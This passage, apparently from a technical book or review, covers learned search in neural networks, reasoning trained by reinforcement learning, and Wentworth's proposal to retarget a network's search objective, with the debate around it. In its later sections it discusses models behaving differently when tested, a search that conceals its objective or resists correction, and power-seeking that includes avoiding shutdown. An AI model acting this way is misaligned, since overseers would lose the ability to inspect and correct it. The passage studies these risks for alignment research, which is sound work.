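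Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find a route between two points in a graph. The transformers learned to search when given a carefully chosen mix of training examples. Each layer combined the sets of points already found to be reachable, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers, as in the doubling method for the grid described earlier. However, the transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the steps solved the problem.

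Later work supports the view that these were failures of learning under particular conditions. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a 12-layer transformer can carry out several standard tree-search methods exactly, so the architecture itself doesn't prevent search. The transformer reads a record of the states explored so far and writes the path to the next state to explore. The construction needs a wider network for a longer search, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find the right weights.

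Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also explain why their models planned so little. If a model wrongly writes "a" before "accountant" during training, it still continues from text containing the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own text has to continue from its mistakes, which may give it more reason to plan. They didn't test this, and the chess results show that imitation can sometimes teach look-ahead. Leela's network learned from the results of a search that had already taken later moves into account when evaluating the first. Its training therefore rewarded getting the difficult first step right in every position, whereas most of the steps in the star graph were easy.

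### Working written out as text

A language model, like a recurrent network, can spread a long computation over many steps. It does this by writing intermediate results and reading them in later forward passes.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made such working much longer. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) described one version in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then receives a score

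A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is that attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 for a correct answer and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely, including the working, even though the program checked only the answer. If longer working leads to correct answers more often, the model learns to write more.

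In the experiment, a model trained this way without any human examples of reasoning went from solving 16% of a set of competition problems to 78%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But if all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning builds on skills a model already has.

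A language model's written working can also contain a search that readers can follow. In the game Countdown, where the aim is to combine numbers to reach a target, a model might try one combination and, if that misses, go back and try another. This is still a search, even though each step may come from a stored response.

Whether a model learns to match the length of its working to the problem depends partly on how heavily training penalises length. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and writing 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises the chance of a correct answer from 97% to 98% on an easy problem and from 10% to 60% on a hard one. Without a length penalty, training slightly favours the long answer even on the easy problem. With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, the extra 9,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.18, so training favours the long answer only on the hard problem.

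Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, but still wrote too much on some simple questions. A model that keeps working until a check succeeds will also write more on harder problems, so the variation doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 judges difficulty in advance.

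## Changing the objective of a learned search

If a network chooses its actions by searching, researchers might be able to change what it pursues without retraining it. In this approach, called *retargeting*, they would change only the search objective and keep the network's world model and search procedure. For example, a maze-solving network that had learned to search for red things could then use the same skill to find doors.

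### The proposal

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, set out this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He supposes that researchers have excellent tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. They would then take three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue.
2. Find its search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

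Wentworth assumes that good tools are available, that the network has a search that can accept different targets, and that it has *natural abstractions*, meaning that it divides the world into much the same concepts as people do. The plan also requires that the network's heuristics and stored values don't keep steering it towards the old objective.

Alignment researchers distinguish between choosing the right objective (*outer alignment*) and getting the trained network to pursue it, rather than something else that earned the same reward in training (*inner alignment*). Retargeting is attractive because it would remove the inner problem by letting researchers set the objective directly, though choosing that objective would be as hard as before. Wentworth thinks many rival proposals only move the inner problem from one component to another.

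He also argues that little is lost if an assumption fails. If there are no natural abstractions, interpretability may not work at all, which would hurt the rival proposals too. If a network has no retargetable search, it may not be very dangerous. The second argument is less convincing, because a chess network can play very well even though researchers have not fully traced any search inside it.

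Wentworth acknowledges that researchers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when the search was only partly formed. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a system far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target could then be disastrous.

### Is there a search to retarget?

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He considers that prediction a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments for it. He also expects training to favour efficiency. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the skill is in proposing the plans, so changing how the network ranks them may achieve little.

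Suppose one in a thousand of the plans the network proposes would serve the new objective. If it compares ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that any of them will, whereas a million plans would include about a thousand that do. A network that compares only a few plans would therefore need to propose different ones once its objective changed.

Wentworth replied that people clearly have a retargetable search, because they can take on almost any task. Someone he knows has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office and ship books abroad by Christmas. But he added that most people mostly operate "out of cache", reusing stored responses instead of searching. If networks are similar, a new search objective would change only the behaviour that the search controls.

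Shah then asked what sets such a search's target from moment to moment, and whether researchers would have to remove that part. Wentworth answered that they should change only the outermost search's target, because changing the targets of the smaller searches inside it would stop the network from breaking a problem into parts. Shah accepted that a network could work this way, but still expected search to play a minor role.

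Even a network that searches may have no separate objective to edit. Taufeeque and colleagues call their Sokoban network a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that searches for ways to meet an objective. But the network favours short routes only because they join up first. It stores no cost per step that researchers could replace to make it prefer another kind of route, so they would have to alter the kernels that extend the routes. These kernels also serve as its world model.

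*Searching for Search* argues more broadly that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn and "don't even know what 'search' is". Tools designed to find the kind of search a chess program uses could miss the kind the Sokoban network uses.

### Heuristics that serve the old goal

Another commenter, Mark Xu, expected retargeting to fail because an efficient search depends on heuristics specific to its goal. He imagined asking the chess program Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so a more useful version of the example is to finish with as many as possible. Stockfish could still search through moves, but its search is efficient because its heuristics pick out moves that are likely to win. A move that gives up three pawns for a queen may be excellent for winning but terrible for keeping pawns.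 Stockfish's tables of solved endgames would also be useless for the new goal.

Xu thinks specialised heuristics multiply the speed of a search rather than adding a little to it, and compares them to a good sorting method. Shuffling ten cards until they fall in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while an efficient sorting method needs a few dozen comparisons.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal, such as the distance estimate that ignores a maze's walls. He expects a general search to include both such heuristics and ways of generating new ones.

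Changing the objective of a learned search works better for some tasks than others. An agent in a maze mostly needs to know where the walls are, and they stay in place when the goal moves. Under a new objective, a chess program could still use its model of how the pieces move, but not its estimates of who is winning. If a learned policy guides the search, as in MuZero, a policy trained for the old objective would steer the search towards the wrong moves.

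One commenter suggested that a retargeted system could pursue human values inefficiently but adequately, as long as it didn't have to compete with systems that kept their original goals. Xu thought that even moderate competition would matter, because the gap in efficiency could be very large. Another commenter pointed out that being able to read a search objective would help researchers even if they couldn't change it, because they could restart training with different settings and check the objective again before using the system.

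### Old values under a new objective

Stored values can also undo a change of objective. Take a planner that looks one step ahead and then relies on cached values, as in the depth-limited planning described earlier. Under its new objective, action A earns 0 now and action B earns 3. The state after A still has a cached value of 10 from the old objective, and the state after B has a cached value of 0. Without discounting, the planner calculates:

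A: 0 + 10 = 10

B: 3 + 0 = 3

It picks A. If nothing after either action has value under the new objective, the correct values are 0 for A and 3 for B, and it should have picked B. Researchers changed the objective at the top of the search, but the old objective still determined the choice through the cached value lower in the search.

Experience can correct this error. If each visit to the state after A moves its cached value halfway to the true value of 0, the value falls to 5 and then to 2.5, and the planner switches to B after two visits. A cached value that is too low can last longer, because the planner may avoid that state and never correct the value.

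Searching further ahead also helps, but only gradually. Suppose that every state the planner can reach through A has an old cached value of 10, and that γ is 0.9. After a search of k steps, A appears to be worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ:

| Steps searched | Apparent value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3 | A |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3 | A |
| 11 | 3.1 | 3 | A |
| 12 | 2.8 | 3 | B |

The planner has to search 12 steps ahead before the old value stops determining its choice. Researchers could instead reset all the cached values to 0, which would fix this decision but leave the planner with no information about anything beyond the end of its search.

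A related problem is that agents with learned world models may not fully adapt when rewards change. In the local change adaptation (LoCA) test, an agent learns to reach two places that give rewards. The reward at the better place then drops below the other's, and the agent experiences the change only near that place. An ideal planner would now go to the other place from any starting point. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero adapted much better than a model-free learner in a simple driving task, but still fell well short of the ideal.

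*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two other agents, DreamerV2 and PlaNet, did not adapt effectively. DreamerV2's world model kept overestimating the reduced reward, apparently because the agent was still learning from records made before the change. Clearing all the records didn't solve the problem, because a network that learns only from recent experience can forget what it learned about places the agent hasn't visited lately.

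More selective changes did work. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), deleting only the outdated records from the changed area let both agents adapt, and DreamerV2 then correctly predicted a reward of about 1 there. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) achieved a similar result with separate models for different parts of the environment.

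These agents learned about the new reward from experience, whereas retargeting would edit the objective directly. In DreamerV2, the outdated quantity was also a predicted reward rather than a cached value. The experiments therefore don't test Wentworth's proposal, but they show that an agent with a world model can keep acting on an old reward.

### Finding the right concept

A network trained only on mazes with red doors may have no separate concept of a door. Its nearest concept might be "red shape in a wall". If researchers aimed the search at that concept, the network would ignore blue doors, even though every step of the retargeting had worked.

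Human values are much harder to define than doors. Wentworth expects that researchers will often have to express the target in terms of the network's internal concepts, rather than find it there ready-made. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". A concept can also change as the network learns. If one vague concept splits into two more precise ones, either could become the search's target.

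One remedy is to keep adjusting the target throughout training, so that training pushes the network to refine the concepts the target depends on. Researchers would then need a good specification of their own, because a poor one would again train the network towards the wrong target.

### Concealment and weaker tools

A network might also behave differently when researchers examine it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model recognised that it was being tested and showed no misaligned behaviour. This is a problem for behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that a model can hide its objective from tools that read its internal activity. Still, a capable search might favour plans that conceal its objective if discovery would lead researchers to change it.

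Some commenters on Wentworth's post suggested running the tools from the start of training, so that researchers could see an objective before the network was able to disguise it, though they acknowledged this could be very expensive. Retargeting early could also help because a capable system with the right objective might later resist changes to it. But if researchers had chosen the wrong objective, the system might resist their corrections too.

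Shah prefers methods that don't require a retargetable search and that still help when the tools are weak. One is *debate*, in which AI systems argue and point out flaws in each other's behaviour. If the tools could detect only whether particular neurons were active, a debater could still use them to show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, but researchers couldn't use them to locate and rewire a search. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depends on whether networks contain a retargetable search and how well each method works with imperfect tools.

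### Plans, goal locations and criteria

Researchers have already changed what networks do by editing their internal activity, but few of these edits come close to changing a search objective. Consider a network that plans a route to some cheese in a maze, and then plans again in a new maze:

| What researchers edit | In the current maze | In the next maze, without another edit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Follows a different route | Plans a route to the cheese |
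| The goal location | Goes to a different place | Plans a route to the cheese |
| The evaluation criterion | Ranks routes by a new standard | Ranks routes by the new standard |

In the Sokoban experiments described earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's plans. At 86% of the points tested, editing the path channels for boxes led the network to make a move the researchers had chosen. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked at about 99% of points. These edits are reliable, but they don't change how the network chooses between plans.

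**Goal locations.** In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the apparent location of a goal. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

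Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict which way the network would go in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged. Their predictions were 82% accurate, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps to reach it. A planner's choice should depend on the number of steps, so this looks more like a response triggered by nearby cheese.

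The activity about halfway through the network consists of 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 maps. Mini and colleagues found 11 maps that tracked the cheese. Copying these maps from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

They then raised a single number in one of the maps, at a position they chose. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. The researchers measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to each target. It was 0.647 when they edited one map and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, those averages mean the network had about a 1.3% or 2.6% chance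 of taking every step correctly, although it could still arrive after a detour. Actually moving the cheese gave better control than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

The researchers also calculated how the cheese changed the network's activity. Subtracting this change made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the change attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If the network had a single scale of value for each goal, both edits should have worked in both directions.

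The results show that researchers can redirect a network without retraining or fully understanding it. They don't show that this network searches, so its goal location may simply trigger a learned response.

Language models have been harder to redirect with small edits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to redirect GPT-OSS-20B on a grid by copying in the model's internal activity from another grid, where either the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying this activity into one layer at a time never changed the model's chosen action in 456 runs. Copying it into every layer always did, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. A probe could find the goal's approximate position in a single layer, so being able to read a goal from a layer doesn't mean that researchers can edit it there.

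*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses more selective edits to steer a model towards an intended sub-goal. An attention head compares a query, which represents the information to find, with keys attached to earlier parts of the text. The researchers can change what the head searches for by transplanting the query from another run, or change what it finds by transplanting the keys and the information that goes with them. Changing the query is closer to Wentworth's idea of giving a search a new target, but a sub-goal covers only one stage of a task, and the task's overall objective stays the same.

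The experiment in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) comes closest to adding a new evaluation criterion. The researchers trained a small network to reach a goal in a grid with two routes, then introduced a preference for one of the routes after training. Their method uses this preference to calculate changes to the network's internal activity, without changing its weights. But the method could work by strengthening responses that lead down one route, without any search that compares the two.

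A change in behaviour doesn't prove that an edit has reached the intended part of a network. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to keep a running value that they could edit. If they changed a stored 5 to a 7, for example, an instruction to add 2 would give 9. Standard steering of language models, however, had little effect at the size of the models' natural changes in activity. The steering that did work was 77 times that size in one model and 26 times in another, so it was probably pushing the models towards an answer rather than changing what they calculated from.

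Researchers have also looked for evaluation signals they might edit. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons" whose activity correlates with reward, and finds that switching them off makes a model reason worse. The paper tentatively suggests that these neurons are part of a system organised around reward. To show that they supply a search objective, researchers would have to change which outcomes activate them and find that the model then chose different plans.

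Retargeting is much easier when programmers have built the planner themselves. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), the planner scores predicted states by their distance from a target, and the researchers can replace the target without changing the world model. The same planners reached goals they had otherwise missed when they aimed at a nearby state from recorded experience instead of the final goal. The paper also proves that scoring by distance from the final goal can leave a planner stuck even if its predictions are perfect.

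### Habits have no search objective

None of these methods can give a habit a new search objective, because a habit has no search objective. Researchers can retrain the habitual response or suppress it. Retraining may have to cover many situations separately, and suppression helps only if the agent has a better response available.

Most networks probably combine habits with whatever planning they do, so old habits could survive a successful change to the planner's objective. The theories of arbitration suggest that an agent that plans only when its habits are uncertain would apply the new objective in unfamiliar situations and keep acting on the old one in familiar ones. By the end of Labiosa and Hanna's final experiment, the agent had stopped using its planner, so changing only the planner's goal would have had no immediate effect.

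Editing could also damage the search and let habits take over. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed their agent's control network, its default policy went to the usual corner whatever the cue indicated. If researchers retargeted a search and the network then returned to its old behaviour, they might think the edit had missed the objective when it had weakened the search. They could test whether the network still found its way around new obstacles.

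A language model's associations from training can interfere with a new goal in a similar way. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in grids that sometimes contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Clear instructions about the goal didn't fully suppress that association.

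### How habits and searches fail

An agent acting on habit tends to repeat the same action when conditions change, even if it no longer works. If it has learned to turn left at a junction, it will walk into a new wall there. Such a failure can cause serious harm if the action is dangerous, but the agent won't work out a way past the wall.

If the maze-runner searches for the wrong thing, such as red objects, closing one route to a red object may only cause it to take another. As in the CoinRun case, an agent can be skilful at reaching the wrong place, and if it searches, it can do so even when the route is new. More capable systems might treat human attempts to stop them as another obstacle.

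*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a reason to expect power-seeking under many different objectives. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, while another keeps nine other outcomes available. If an objective ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome is among the nine 90% of the time. An agent that can reach whichever outcome its objective ranks highest will therefore usually choose the action that keeps more options open. In the real world, that might mean acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The calculation assumes that all rankings are equally likely, but training and deliberate retargeting make some objectives more likely than others.

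The argument also requires an agent capable enough for its objective to affect what it does. The same paper describes a game in which an agent can find a sword only by leaving the first room. None of the rewards in the paper would get DQN, a standard model-free algorithm, to explore the other rooms, so switching between them could not make it fetch the sword, whether or not fetching it was a good idea.
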